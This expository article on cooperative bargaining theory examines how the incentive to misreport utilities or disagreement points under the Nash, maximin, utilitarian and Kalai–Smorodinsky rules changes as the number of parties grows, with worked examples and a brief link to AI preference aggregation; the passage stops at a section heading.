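# Incentives to misreport utilities in bargaining as the number of parties grows

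## Bargaining rules, what parties report, and how to measure the gain from lying

Bargaining theory studies how parties with conflicting interests can settle on one agreement that all of them prefer to having none. Cooperative bargaining theory, which John Nash founded with a 1950 paper, describes a negotiation as a rule that selects one agreement based on the parties' utilities, leaving out the offers and counter-offers. Utilities are numbers representing how much each party values every possible agreement and failure to agree. Economists interpret such a rule either as a prediction of where real negotiators end up or as a recommendation for an arbitrator.

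An arbitrator cannot observe the parties' utilities, so it has to ask for them. That gives each party a reason to exaggerate its losses or to claim that it would do well without a deal. How much a party gains by misreporting, and whether that gain shrinks, stays the same or grows as more parties join, depends heavily on the bargaining rule and on what the parties are bargaining over. The problem also arises when developers train one AI system on the preferences of many people who want different things from it. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey of this work, treats strategic reporting as the main issue for methods that model aggregating preferences as a game.

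### The problem and the rules

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, writes the bargaining problem for $n$ parties as a pair $(S, d)$. Each element $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of $S$ lists the parties' utilities from one possible agreement, and $d = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$ lists their utilities if they reach no agreement. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can bring about $d$ by refusing. The theory assumes that some agreement makes every party better off than $d$ and that $S$ is convex, which means that the parties can agree to a lottery between two agreements and that each values the lottery at its expected utility. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that the two most prominent bargaining rules both require convexity.

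A party's gain from an agreement is $x_i - d_i$. The Nash rule selects the agreement with the largest product of gains:

$$\max_{x \in S,\; x \ge d} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - d_i).$$

Because the gains multiply, only percentage changes matter. A change that raises one party's gain by 10 percent and lowers another's by 5 percent increases the product, whatever scale each party uses to measure utility.

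The maximin rule, which much of the literature calls egalitarian, makes the smallest gain as large as possible:

$$\max_{x \in S,\; x \ge d} \; \min_{i} \,(x_i - d_i).$$

If several agreements tie on the smallest gain, the rule compares them on the next smallest, and so on. The simpler version that Kıbrıs presents stops at the first step and equalises gains. If one party cannot rise above a certain level whatever the others do, the simpler version can leave out possible improvements for everyone else.

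The utilitarian rule selects the agreement with the largest sum of reported utilities, $\sum_i x_i$. Disagreement utilities do not appear in that sum, so the rule can select an agreement that a party likes less than no agreement, unless the arbitrator first excludes such agreements. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the main alternative to Nash's, gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any agreement acceptable to all.

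These rules use only $S$ and $d$, so two negotiations about entirely different things receive the same solution if these are the same. Critics object to this on philosophical grounds, but it also means that the rules give an arbitrator no way to check whether a reported number is false.

### What a party can misreport

A party can misreport the scale or curvature of its utility, its ranking of the outcomes, or its disagreement utility. An example from Kıbrıs illustrates misreports of scale and curvature. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The Union wants a low tariff, the candidate wants a high one, and both get a utility of 0 if the talks fail. Kıbrıs calculates the Nash and maximin tariffs for four pairs of utilities. The utilitarian tariffs are those that maximise the sum of the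 same utilities.

| Union's utility | Candidate's utility | Nash tariff | Maximin tariff | Utilitarian tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-t$ | $t$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | any (all tie) |
| $1-t$ | $\sqrt{t}$ | 1/3 | 0.38 | 1/4 |
| $\sqrt{1-t}$ | $\sqrt{t}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $2(1-t)$ | $t$ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

The last row differs from the first only in that the Union has doubled all its reported utilities. Under the Nash rule the tariff stays the same, because doubling the Union's gains doubles every product of gains and leaves their order unchanged. Under the maximin rule the Union now appears to gain twice as much from any given tariff, so the tariff rises to 2/3 to equalize the two parties' reported gains. Under the utilitarian rule the tariff falls to 0. A party therefore benefits from understating its gains under the maximin rule and overstating them under the utilitarian rule, but rescaling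 them has no effect under the Nash rule. Adding a constant to all of a party's utilities, including its disagreement utility, doesn't change the outcome under any of the three rules.

The curvature of a party's utility function reflects its attitude to risk. A candidate with utility $\sqrt{t}$ is indifferent between a guaranteed tariff of 1/4 and a coin toss between 0 and 1, which most people would call cautious. In the second row, it loses a good part of the tariff under every rule in the table because of this caution. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which two parties choose a point $x$ between 0 and 1. The first has cost $x^2$, the second has cost $(x-1)^2$, and each bears a cost of 1 if they disagree. The Nash rule selects the midpoint. If the first party's cost becomes $x^4$, its ranking of the points does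 not change, but the Nash outcome moves (to about 0.60, on a direct calculation, which is further from the 0 that this party wants). The paper points out that such distortions need not be deliberate. A party may distort its utilities to bias the result, but distortion can also arise when someone fits numerical utilities to a person's choices between pairs of options, as developers do in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models.

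Some bargaining rules use only the parties' rankings of the possible agreements and ignore curvature. According to Kıbrıs, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that with two parties and infinitely many possible agreements, the only such rules are dictatorship and the rule that always selects disagreement. Thomson (2022) notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that with more than two parties, there is a rule that depends only on rankings, treats the parties alike and wastes nothing.

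A party can lie credibly about its ranking of possible agreements only if the others don't already know it. No one would believe a candidate country that claimed to want lower tariffs on its imports, for example. When rankings are known, a party can distort only the curvature of its utility function under the Nash rule, but if they are private, it can also pretend to like what it dislikes. Economists use a distortion game to study what happens when all parties misreport at once. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) sets up this game for any number of parties. Each party declares a utility function, the rule computes an agreement from the declarations, and each party judges that agreement by its true utility.

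Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, observe that under all the major bargaining solutions a higher disagreement utility helps a party, or at least never hurts it. Negotiation manuals likewise advise people to improve their best alternative to an agreement. For the Nash and maximin rules, this effect follows from the formulas, which use only the difference $x_i - d_i$. Under these rules, a party that claims an outside offer worth 0.2 more than the true one therefore reports the same gains as if it had claimed that every agreement was worth 0.2 less to it than it really is.

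The other parties often cannot verify such claims, and van Damme and Lang ask why they should respond to them at all. In their model, everyone knows what each agreement is worth to each party, and only the disagreement utilities are private. Suppose that these are statistically independent, that every party finds it best to be truthful, and that the parties always reach an efficient agreement. Then no party's expected utility can depend on its disagreement utility, because if one claim brought better terms than another, every party would make that claim, whatever its true position. This argument holds for any number of parties. For two parties, van Damme and Lang extend it to correlated disagreement utilities when the efficient agreements form a straight line in utility space and every combination of disagreement utilities is possible. A rule that always finds an efficient agreement and on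 average rewards a good outside position therefore gives some party an incentive to misreport its position. This leaves open how large the incentive is and how it changes as more parties join.

### Divided resources and common outcomes

Incentives to misreport depend largely on whether the parties divide a resource, such as land or money, or share a common outcome, such as a law or the height of a dam. Kıbrıs (2002) analyses the two cases separately and needs stronger assumptions for common outcomes. One reason is that an arbitrator can lower one party's utility in a divided resource by discarding part of its share, without affecting anyone else, but has no comparable way to do this with a public good. Real negotiations can combine the two cases. In Kıbrıs's public-good model, the parties jointly decide how much of the good to produce, which is the same for everyone, and how much each party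 pays.

The distinction between dividing a resource and choosing a common outcome matters for large groups because a liar benefits differently in each case. A liar can gain from a divided resource only by increasing its own share. With a common outcome, the liar gets the full benefit of a shift of a given size, however many other parties there are. Its gain can fall as parties join only if the shift gets smaller, which depends on how much weight the rule gives to one report among many.

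We compare the rules on two examples, first with truthful reports. In one example, $n$ parties share $n$ units of computing time. A party's utility is the number of units $x_i$ it receives, and everyone gets 0 if they don't reach an agreement. The Nash rule maximises $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$ subject to $\sum_i x_i = n$. A product with a fixed sum is largest when its factors are equal, so each party receives one unit. The maximin rule gives the same division. The utilitarian rule doesn't select a single division, because every division that uses the whole supply has total utility $n$. The supply grows with the number of parties so that the honest share stays at one unit. If a party's gain from lying falls as $n$ rises, a shrinking share therefore can't be the cause.

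In the other example, the parties bargain over a common outcome, the frequency $p$ with which an AI system grants a contested kind of request. Of the $n$ parties, $n-1$ have utility $p$, and the remaining party, which objects to these requests, has utility $1-p$. All get 0 if they don't reach an agreement. Unlike computing time, which can go to different users in different amounts, $p$ is the same for every party. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the general task, in which designers have to reconcile divergent preferences in a single model when an AI system's decisions affect more than one person.

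The Nash rule maximises $p^{\,n-1}(1-p)$. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{n-1}{p} = \frac{1}{1-p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The maximin rule maximizes the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which gives $p = 1/2$ for every $n$. The sum of utilities is $1 + (n-2)p$, so the utilitarian rule sets $p = 1$ when $n > 2$.

| Number of parties | Nash | Maximin | Utilitarian |
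|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | any (all tie) |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 |

Under the Nash rule, the objector keeps a utility of $1/n$, in proportion to its numbers. Under maximin it keeps 1/2 even against 99 others, and under the utilitarian rule it keeps nothing. So even when parties report honestly, one party's report carries very different weight under the three rules. People will disagree about which rule is fair, and the answer may well depend on what the requests are.

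### Three measures of the gain from lying

Let $f$ be the rule, $u_i$ the true utility of party $i$, $\hat u_i$ what it reports, and $u_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else. The ex post gain from lying is the benefit of the best misreport to a party that knows all the other reports:

$$\max_{\hat u_i} \; u_i\big(f(\hat u_i, u_{-i})\big) - u_i\big(f(u_i, u_{-i})\big).$$

The incentive ratio replaces the difference with a quotient and looks for the worst case. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, define it as

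$$\gamma(f) = \sup_{u,\, i,\, \hat u_i} \; \frac{u_i\big(f(\hat u_i, u_{-i})\big)}{u_i\big(f(u_i, u_{-i})\big)},$$

with the conventions that $0/0 = 1$ and that $x/0 = \infty$ for positive $x$. A ratio of 1 means that no one can ever profit from a lie. A ratio of 2 means that no one can more than double its utility.

The interim gain from lying belongs to a party that knows only how likely the various reports of the others are, and has to settle on a lie before seeing them:

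$$\max_{\hat u_i} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ u_i\big(f(\hat u_i, u_{-i})\big) - u_i\big(f(u_i, u_{-i})\big) \Big].$$

The expected gain from a lie chosen in advance cannot exceed the average of the ex post gains, because a party that can choose a different lie for each situation does at least as well.

A small example from Aziz and colleagues shows how much the measures can differ. Seven voters divide a budget among three projects, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The money goes to projects, not voters, so this is a common outcome. Each voter names the projects it approves of, and its utility is the fraction of the budget they receive. Two voters approve only $a$, three approve $a$ and $b$, the sixth approves $b$ and $c$, and the seventh approves only $c$. Under the maximin rule, $a$ and $c$ receive half each, and every voter has utility 1/2. If the sixth voter names only $b$, the rule has to give $b$ a share to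 satisfy that voter, and each project receives a third. The sixth voter's true utility is now 2/3. Its ex post gain is 1/6, and its utility has risen by a factor of 4/3, so the rule's incentive ratio is at least 4/3.

Now suppose that the sixth voter is sure of the first five ballots but not of the seventh. The seventh voter approves only $c$, as before, with probability $q$, and otherwise approves only $b$. If the seventh voter approves $b$, then $a$ and $b$ receive half each whether or not the sixth voter lies, so the lie gains nothing. The expected gain from lying is therefore $q/6$. For $q = 0.06$ this is 0.01, although the ex post gain when the seventh voter approves $c$ is still 1/6 and the factor is still 4/3.

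The ratio and the difference can also rank two situations in opposite orders. A party that raises its utility from 0.01 to 0.02 by lying doubles it but gains only 0.01, while the sixth voter's utility rises by far more but by a smaller factor. Neither measure means much without a convention for the zero point and unit of utility. Multiplying a party's utilities by ten multiplies its ex post gain by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged, while adding a constant changes the ratio but not the gain. Both examples above therefore fix the disagreement utility at 0 and give every party the same unit.

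The ratio can also overstate the gain from lying. Researchers first used it for Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets purchase divisible goods at prices that clear the market. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) cites tight bounds for these markets of 2, 2 and $e^{1/e}$ (about 1.44) for three standard families of utility functions, but also constructs a market with linear utilities in which the ratio tends to infinity. The lie itself accounts for little of that ratio, because the market has several equilibria and the definition compares a bad one under honest reporting with a good one under dishonest reporting.

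The right measure depends on what a party can find out about the others. Members of a five-person committee may know one another's positions well enough that the ex post gain is realistic. One user among a million has at best a rough idea of how the others will report, so the interim gain better reflects that user's incentive to lie. Economists who study large markets use the interim gain to define rules that are "strategy-proof in the large", which roughly means that this gain vanishes as the number of parties grows.

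## Dividing a resource: misreporting between two parties and among many

A party usually needs some idea of what the others will report to choose a good lie. Under the Nash rule, it doesn't need this when the parties are dividing a single good and everyone knows that each of them wants more of it. Pretending to be less cautious than it is then works at least as well as any other lie, whatever the others report.

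### Why caution is costly under the Nash rule

Suppose that party $i$ has utility $u_i(x_i)$ from its own share $x_i$ and that all parties get 0 if they don't agree. The product of utilities is largest when the sum of their logarithms is largest, so at the Nash division the ratio

$$\frac{u_i'(x_i)}{u_i(x_i)}$$

is the same for every party. It measures the percentage by which a little more of the good would raise that party's utility, and only percentage changes matter to the Nash rule. A party with utility $x$ has the ratio $1/x$, and one with utility $\sqrt{x}$ has only $1/(2x)$. The cautious party gets most of its utility from the first units, so further units add little in percentage terms and the rule gives them to someone else.

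Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under the Nash rule, a party does better if its opponent becomes more risk-averse but keeps the same ranking of outcomes. Nielsen extended the result to $n$ parties in *Risk sensitivity in bargaining with more than two participants* (1984).

The same ratio shows that the best lie is a linear utility function if the arbitrator accepts only concave ones, which rules out any report of a taste for gambling. At any $x$, the slope of a concave function that starts at 0 is at most its average slope from 0 to $x$, so the ratio is at most $1/x$. A linear function has a ratio of $1/x$ at every $x$, so no concave report can secure a larger share than a linear one, whatever concave utilities the others report. Crawford and Varian (1979) established this for a single good in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Yakar Kannai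 had shown in 1977 that when there are several goods and everyone knows the parties' rankings, a party should report the least concave utility function that fits its ranking.

These results apply only to agreements whose outcomes are certain, such as a division of goods. Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that risk aversion can be an advantage when the agreements are risky. A plausible reason is that a party that dislikes gambles may need better terms before it will accept one.

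The type of risk a party fears also matters. For any bargainer, *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) constructs another who is more cautious about every gamble except those that could end in breakdown or something almost as bad, yet who does better against every opponent. Under the Nash rule, aversion to bad outcomes weakens a party, but its attitude to gambles among good outcomes does not. A party that wants to look like a strong bargainer should therefore pretend not to fear a breakdown.

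### One liar among honest parties

In the computing-time example, where $n$ parties share $n$ units, let one party have true utility $\sqrt{x}$ while the others have utility $x$ and report it truthfully. If the cautious party is honest too, the Nash rule maximises $\sqrt{x_1}\,x_2 \cdots x_n$, and the cautious party receives

$$x_1 = \frac{0.5\,n}{n-0.5}.$$

If the party reports linear utility instead, it receives one unit. With two parties, its share rises from 0.67 to 1 and its true utility rises by about 22 percent. With ten parties, its share rises from 0.53 to 1 and its true utility by 38 percent. As $n$ grows, the honest share falls toward one half and the increase in utility approaches $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 41 percent.

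The gain from lying grows with the number of parties because an honest cautious party loses more in a larger group. With two parties, whatever the cautious one gives up goes to the other, whose share rises to 1.33. A further unit then adds a smaller percentage to the other party's utility, so the rule stops moving units in that direction fairly soon. With a hundred parties, the same concession is spread so thinly that no other party's share changes much, and this limit is much weaker. The other parties also have little reason to investigate a lie, since each of them loses only about 0.005 units when $n=100$, compared with a third of a unit when $n=2$.

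The gain does have a ceiling. Let $x$ be the liar's honest share and $u$ its true utility. When the others report linear utilities, the common ratio at the honest division is at most 1, so $u'(x) \le u(x)$. A concave function lies below its tangent, which gives

$$u(1) \le u(x) + (1-x)\,u'(x) \le (2-x)\,u(x).$$

Lying about curvature therefore cannot double the party's utility in this example, whatever its true (concave) utility is. For utilities of the form $x^a$, the factor by which lying multiplies the party's utility approaches $(1/a)^a$ in a large group. The largest value of this limit is $e^{1/e}$, about 1.44, which is also one of the known bounds on the incentive ratio in Fisher markets. But the gain persists as parties join, even for a party that can only guess at the other reports, so the Nash rule is not strategy-proof in the large if parties can lie about curvature.

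The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does much worse. It gives every party the same fraction of the utility it would get from the whole supply. The cautious party's maximum is $\sqrt{n}$, and it needs only a very small share to reach that fraction. If it reports honestly, it receives 0.76 units when $n=2$, 0.12 when $n=10$ and 0.01 when $n=100$. Reporting a linear utility again raises its share to 1, which multiplies its utility by almost ten when $n=100$. This factor grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$.

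A party with linear utility has nothing to gain from a concave report under the Nash rule, but it can lie about its disagreement utility. Suppose it falsely claims an outside option worth $c$ units. The Nash rule now equalises $x_1-c$ with the shares of the others, and the party receives

$$x_1 = 1 + c\left(1-\frac1n\right).$$

The maximin rule gives the same division, because it equalises the same gains. With two parties, the liar keeps half of what it falsely claims and the honest party loses the other half, while with a hundred parties the liar keeps 99 percent. Neither formula prevents a much higher $c$. If everyone else is honest and the arbitrator believes any claim, a claim just below $n$ gets the liar almost the entire supply.

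Under the maximin rule a party can also understate its utility. If it reports $kx$ with $k$ below 1, the rule makes $kx_1$ equal to each of the other shares, so

$$x_1 = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)k}.$$

As the number of parties grows, the share of a party that reports $k$ times its true utility tends to $1/k$. A party that reports half its true utility gets 1.33 of the 2 units when there are two parties, and close to 2 units in a large group. Smaller values of $k$ give it more, so the rule needs some way to fix the scale of the reports. Under the utilitarian rule, a party gains by overstating instead, and one that reports $1.01x$ when the others report $x$ receives all $n$ units.

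The table collects these calculations for one liar among honest parties with linear utility. The liar's true utility is $\sqrt{x}$ in the first two columns of gains and $x$ in the last two.

| Number of parties | Nash: reports $x$, rise in utility | Kalai–Smorodinsky: reports $x$, rise in utility | Nash or maximin: claims outside option of 0.5, extra units | Maximin: reports $x/2$, extra units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
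| 2 | 22% | 14% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 38% | 188% | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 41% | 890% | 0.495 | 0.98 |

None of these gains shrinks as $n$ grows. The misreporting party gains at the other parties' expense, and when there are more of them, each one's reported position changes less and the rule corrects less in their favour.

### When everyone lies about utility

The result may be quite different if every party can work out its best lie. Under the Nash rule with a single good and concave reports, all parties report linear utility and receive equal shares. If they are all equally cautious, honest reporting would have given the same division. If some are more cautious than others, lying removes the disadvantage they would have had under honest reporting. In this setting, an arbitrator could get the same result by dividing the good equally without asking for utilities.

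The lies cancel out only because reports must be concave. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, drops this restriction for two parties, arguing that a party willing to lie about its utility has no reason to stop at a linear report. Both parties can then claim to be risk-loving. If their reports together make the set of feasible utilities non-convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

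No report is dominant in this game, and it has a continuum of equilibria. If each party's reported utility is scaled from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, the Nash rule with two parties and a convex set always gives each party at least half of its maximum reported utility. A party whose reported utility reaches one half only at a 60 percent share has in effect demanded 60 percent. The other party can accept by reporting a utility compatible with that demand, or let the coin toss decide. Gómez proves that an efficient division can arise in equilibrium exactly when both parties like it at least as much as the coin toss.

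In his example the parties divide two goods, and the first is more cautious than the second. Honest reports give the first party a third of each good. If the arbitrator accepts only concave reports, the first party pretends to be less cautious, the second cannot do the same, and they split the goods equally. With unrestricted reports, the first party can end up with anything from a quarter to a half. A party that can commit to its report first can choose its preferred point in this range. Requiring concave reports therefore benefits the cautious party, although the usual justification for the rule is technical.

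With several goods, parties may also hide which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two parties who do this under a class of rules that includes those of Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. He found that certain market outcomes, which he called "constrained" Walrasian, are equilibria of the distortion game. Here, a Walrasian division is the result when the parties start with equal amounts of every good and trade at fixed prices that make demand for each good equal its supply. The constrained version adds that no party can plan to buy more of a good than exists.

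Kıbrıs proves a similar result for any number of parties, each of which starts with some of every good and keeps it if the talks fail. The result applies to every bargaining rule that wastes nothing and leaves no party worse off, by its own report, than without an agreement. In the proof, all parties report the same linear utility, which weights each good in proportion to its price in a constrained Walrasian division. If one party changes its report, the rule must still give each of the others goods worth at least as much, at those prices, as the goods that party started with. The party that deviates can then get goods worth at most as much as its own starting goods. The Walrasian division already gives it what it likes best within that budget, so it cannot gain by changing its report.

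The reports in such an equilibrium are identical, contain no information about what the parties want, and make it seem that there is nothing to gain from trade. Thomson (1984), in *The Manipulability of Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, found a similar result for a broad group of allocation rules, under which the parties' initial position appears efficient at equilibrium. Many divisions then tie according to the reports, and in Kıbrıs's model each party also proposes how to break the tie. The parties reach a Walrasian division only if their proposals lead to it. This is difficult for a large group whose members don't know one another's preferences, because they would first have to find the market prices.

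Kıbrıs also proves the converse, that every equilibrium with linear reports gives a constrained Walrasian division. For more than two parties, his proof needs a condition called interiority: each party strictly prefers any bundle containing some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. If two parties report different relative values for the goods, an efficient rule leaves one of them without some good. Under interiority, that party would rather tell the truth and get at least the utility of what it started with, so the reports were not an equilibrium. Without the condition this step fails, because a party may be content with none of some good. The converse is also limited to linear reports. Sobel gave an example of equilibria with other reports, and Gómez notes that no one has characterised the full set of equilibria.

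*Coalitional Fairness and Distortion of Utilities* (Lahiri, 1989) obtains the first half of the result for any finite number of parties under another class of rules, which choose divisions that are fair between groups as well as individuals. Together, these results suggest that lying need not make the division of known goods worse as the group grows. But they describe equilibria and give little information about what happens when the parties fail to reach one.

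Interiority matters more when the parties bargain over a public good and how to pay for it. The equilibrium outcomes then correspond to Lindahl allocations, in which each party pays its own price per unit of the public good, the prices add up to the cost, and all parties want the same amount at their own prices. Kıbrıs proves this equivalence for any number of parties under interiority, but it can fail even for two parties without that condition.

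In one of his examples, each party has 0.5 units of money, and one unit of money produces one unit of the public good. The second party violates interiority, because it values the public good so highly that it doesn't mind having no money left. The bargaining rule is discontinuous, and a small change in the first party's report can shift control of the outcome from one party to the other. At one equilibrium they produce 0.7 units of the public good, the first party keeps 0.3 units of money and the second keeps none. Both would be better off if the first party spent another 0.1 on the public good, but any report that could change the outcome would shift control in a way that hurts the first party. A continuous rule does not fully solve the problem, because two parties who both understate the value of the public good can end up producing none, even though both would gain from some.

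### How much a liar needs to know

Even when a rule can be manipulated, a profitable lie may be hard to find. In *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) examine this difficulty for online services such as Spliddit, where each user spreads 1,000 points over the objects to be divided. They compare the rule that maximises the Nash product with an egalitarian rule, which rescales the reports so that every party values the whole collection at 1 and then applies maximin. Because of the rescaling, a party cannot gain by multiplying all its reported values by the same factor.

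Under the egalitarian rule, a party can profit from small lies without knowing much about the others, by exaggerating the value of what it concedes and understating the value of what it gets. In one example, three parties divide four goods. The first party values good $a$ at 3, $b$ and $c$ at 1 each, and $d$ at 0. If it reports honestly, it receives 55/59 of $a$. If it reports that $a$ is worth only 2.5, it appears worse off than the others, so the rule gives it all of $a$, which raises its true utility by about 7 percent.

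Under the Nash product, a small change in a party's report about a good it doesn't receive has no effect on the division. Lying about a good it does receive can benefit the party, but whether it should overstate or understate the good's value depends on all the reports. In another example from the same paper, a party with true value $\alpha$ for a good does best to report $\sqrt{\alpha}$, which overstates the value if $\alpha$ is below 1 and understates it if $\alpha$ is above 1.

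A calculation for larger groups suggests that the size of the gain also differs. Let $n$ parties divide $n$ goods. Each party has a different favourite, which it values at 3, and it values every other good at 1. With honest reports, both rules give each party its favourite, for a utility of 3. Now one party reports that it values its favourite at only 1/2.

| Number of parties | Liar's true utility, Nash product | Liar's true utility, egalitarian rule |
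|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.25 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 3.45 | 4.48 |
| 100 | 3.50 | 5.36 |

With two parties, the gain from lying is nearly the same under the Nash product and the egalitarian rule. In a large group, the same lie raises the party's utility by about a sixth under the Nash product and by almost four fifths under the egalitarian rule. The Nash product gives the same division as a market in which all parties have equal budgets (competitive equilibrium from equal incomes). The lie lowers the price of the liar's favourite good, and the liar can spend the savings on other goods but can't exceed its budget. The egalitarian rule has no such limit, and takes a little from each of the other parties until the liar's reported utility equals theirs.

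Choosing another rule will not remove the incentive altogether. Bogomolnaia and colleagues cite a proof that, even with additive utilities, no efficient rule that treats equal parties equally is strategy-proof. Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018) argue in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* that a party who knows the other's utilities can manipulate any efficient two-party negotiation method. They reach a similar conclusion for larger groups when a few parties collude.

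### How disagreement claims escalate

In Kıbrıs's model, everyone can see what each party starts with (its endowment), and therefore what it would keep without an agreement. He remarks that parties could also misreport their endowments if these were unobservable, but leaves that case open. The computing-time example shows how serious this kind of misreporting can become.

Suppose all parties have linear utility and a true disagreement utility of 0, and party $i$ claims an outside option worth $c_i$ units. As long as the claims add up to no more than $n$, the Nash and maximin rules both give each party its claim plus an equal part of what remains:

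$$x_i = c_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(n - \sum_{j} c_j\Big).$$

Each additional unit that a party claims brings it $1-1/n$ units, whatever the others have claimed, until nothing remains to be shared. If no one can credibly claim more than some limit below one unit, everyone claims the limit and the lies cancel out, much as lies about curvature do. Without such a limit, the parties have reason to raise their claims until these add up to $n$, at which point $x_i = c_i$ and the bargaining rule only gives each party what it claimed.

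This is Nash's demand game, in which each party names a share and receives it if the shares are compatible; otherwise, all get nothing. Any set of non-negative claims that adds up to $n$ is an equilibrium, because a party that raised its claim would cause a breakdown and one that lowered its claim would receive less. One party may get almost everything, or each may get one unit. The rule's fairness criterion does not affect which of these outcomes occurs.

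Breakdown can also be an equilibrium. If every party claims $n/(n-1)$ units, the claims of any $n-1$ parties use up the whole supply. The remaining party could make agreement possible only by claiming nothing, so it gains nothing by lowering its claim. With two parties, this deadlock occurs only if each claims everything. With ten, it occurs if each claims about 11 percent more than an equal share, and with a hundred, about 1 percent more.

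Real parties are also unlikely to know exactly how much they can claim before the talks collapse. Suppose that each party aims at some claim, but that the arbitrator reads it with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 units. The talks fail if the claims, as read, exceed the supply. Write $m_i$ for the claim party $i$ aims at, $\mu = n-\sum_j m_j$ for the amount the parties intend to leave unclaimed, and $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function. The party's expected utility is

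$$\left(m_i + \frac{\mu}{n}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The first factor is the party's average share if the talks succeed, and the second is the probability that they succeed. When each party chooses its best $m_i$ given the others' choices, the result is as follows.

| Number of parties | Claim each party aims at | Probability of breakdown | Expected units per party |
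|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 3% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 61% | 0.39 |

A party that raises its claim keeps nearly all the benefit, while the others share the loss from a breakdown. In a larger group the total claim also varies more by chance, so one party's restraint does less to prevent a breakdown. If the assumed error were smaller, the exact figures would change and the problem would appear only in larger groups, but the direction of the effect would be the same.

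The errors do remove the problem of multiple equilibria. In the one that remains, all parties expect the same share, because a party with more to lose from a breakdown has a stronger reason to moderate its claim. The economist Rasmusen uses the same intuition in a model of splitting a pie in which toughness raises the risk of breakdown. In the computing-time example, any division the parties reach is therefore fair, but a hundred parties usually fail to reach one.

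## Strategy-proofness in the large

In the calculations above, a single liar's gain never shrank as parties joined. Such gains do shrink when the parties trade at common prices, because a trader who lies can profit only by moving the prices, and one trader among thousands barely moves them. Strategy-proofness in the large extends this reasoning to rules that use no prices. A rule meets this standard if a party that treated the overall pattern of reports as fixed would not want to lie.

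### Large exchange economies

Hurwicz proved in 1972 that no strategy-proof rule always reaches a Walrasian division in a finite exchange economy. But Roberts and Postlewaite showed in 1976 that the gain from lying becomes negligible as the economy grows.

In a simple example market, each of $n$ parties starts with one unit of computing time and one unit of storage. A party that ends up with $x$ units of computing time and $y$ units of storage has utility $x^{a}y^{1-a}$, and only that party knows its weight $a$. At any prices, it spends the fraction $a$ of its wealth on computing time. If the average reported weight is $\bar a$, a party that reports $a_i$ therefore receives $a_i/\bar a$ units of computing time and $(1-a_i)/(1-\bar a)$ units of storage. If one party's true weight is 0.8 and the others honestly report weights that average 0.5, that party gains by understating its weight, because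 doing so lowers the price of computing time.

| Number of parties | Most profitable report | Rise in true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.798 | 0.001% |

A party's gain from misreporting falls roughly as $1/n^2$. Its influence on prices is of order $1/n$, and because a lie also leads it to buy the wrong mix of goods, only a lie of order $1/n$ is worth telling. The gain is the product of the party's influence on prices and the size of its lie.

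Roberts and Postlewaite's result applies only when market-clearing prices vary continuously around the other traders' reports. Where prices jump, even a small trader may trigger the jump. According to *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*, Hammond (1979), Champsaur and Laroque (1982) and Jackson (1992) built on this work to prove that the Walrasian rule is asymptotically strategy-proof in large exchange economies. Jackson and Manelli (1997) gave conditions under which the outcome stays approximately competitive even when every trader misreports. For double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit bids and a single price clears the market, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) found that traders in equilibrium misstate their values by an amount that falls at least as fast as $1/n$.

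A designer might still prefer a rule that makes honesty exactly optimal at every size, but *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* (Córdoba and Hammond, 1998) explains why this is difficult. With a continuum of traders, each of them negligible, the Walrasian rule is exactly strategy-proof. In finite economies, however, Barberà and Jackson had shown that a strategy-proof rule must restrict trade to proportions fixed in advance if it also balances supply and demand, treats the parties alike, leaves nobody worse off and never lets a party change the others' bundles without changing its own. Such rules do not become efficient however large the economy grows.

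Córdoba and Hammond get around this result by having one party absorb any imbalance between supply and demand. The others form two groups, each of which trades at prices based only on the other group's reports. Small transaction fees make it likely that the balancing party doesn't lose. As the economy grows, the division becomes Walrasian for everyone except that party. In almost all economies, the probability that someone can profit from lying when the others are honest also tends to zero, so the construction achieves only approximate honesty.

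### The definition

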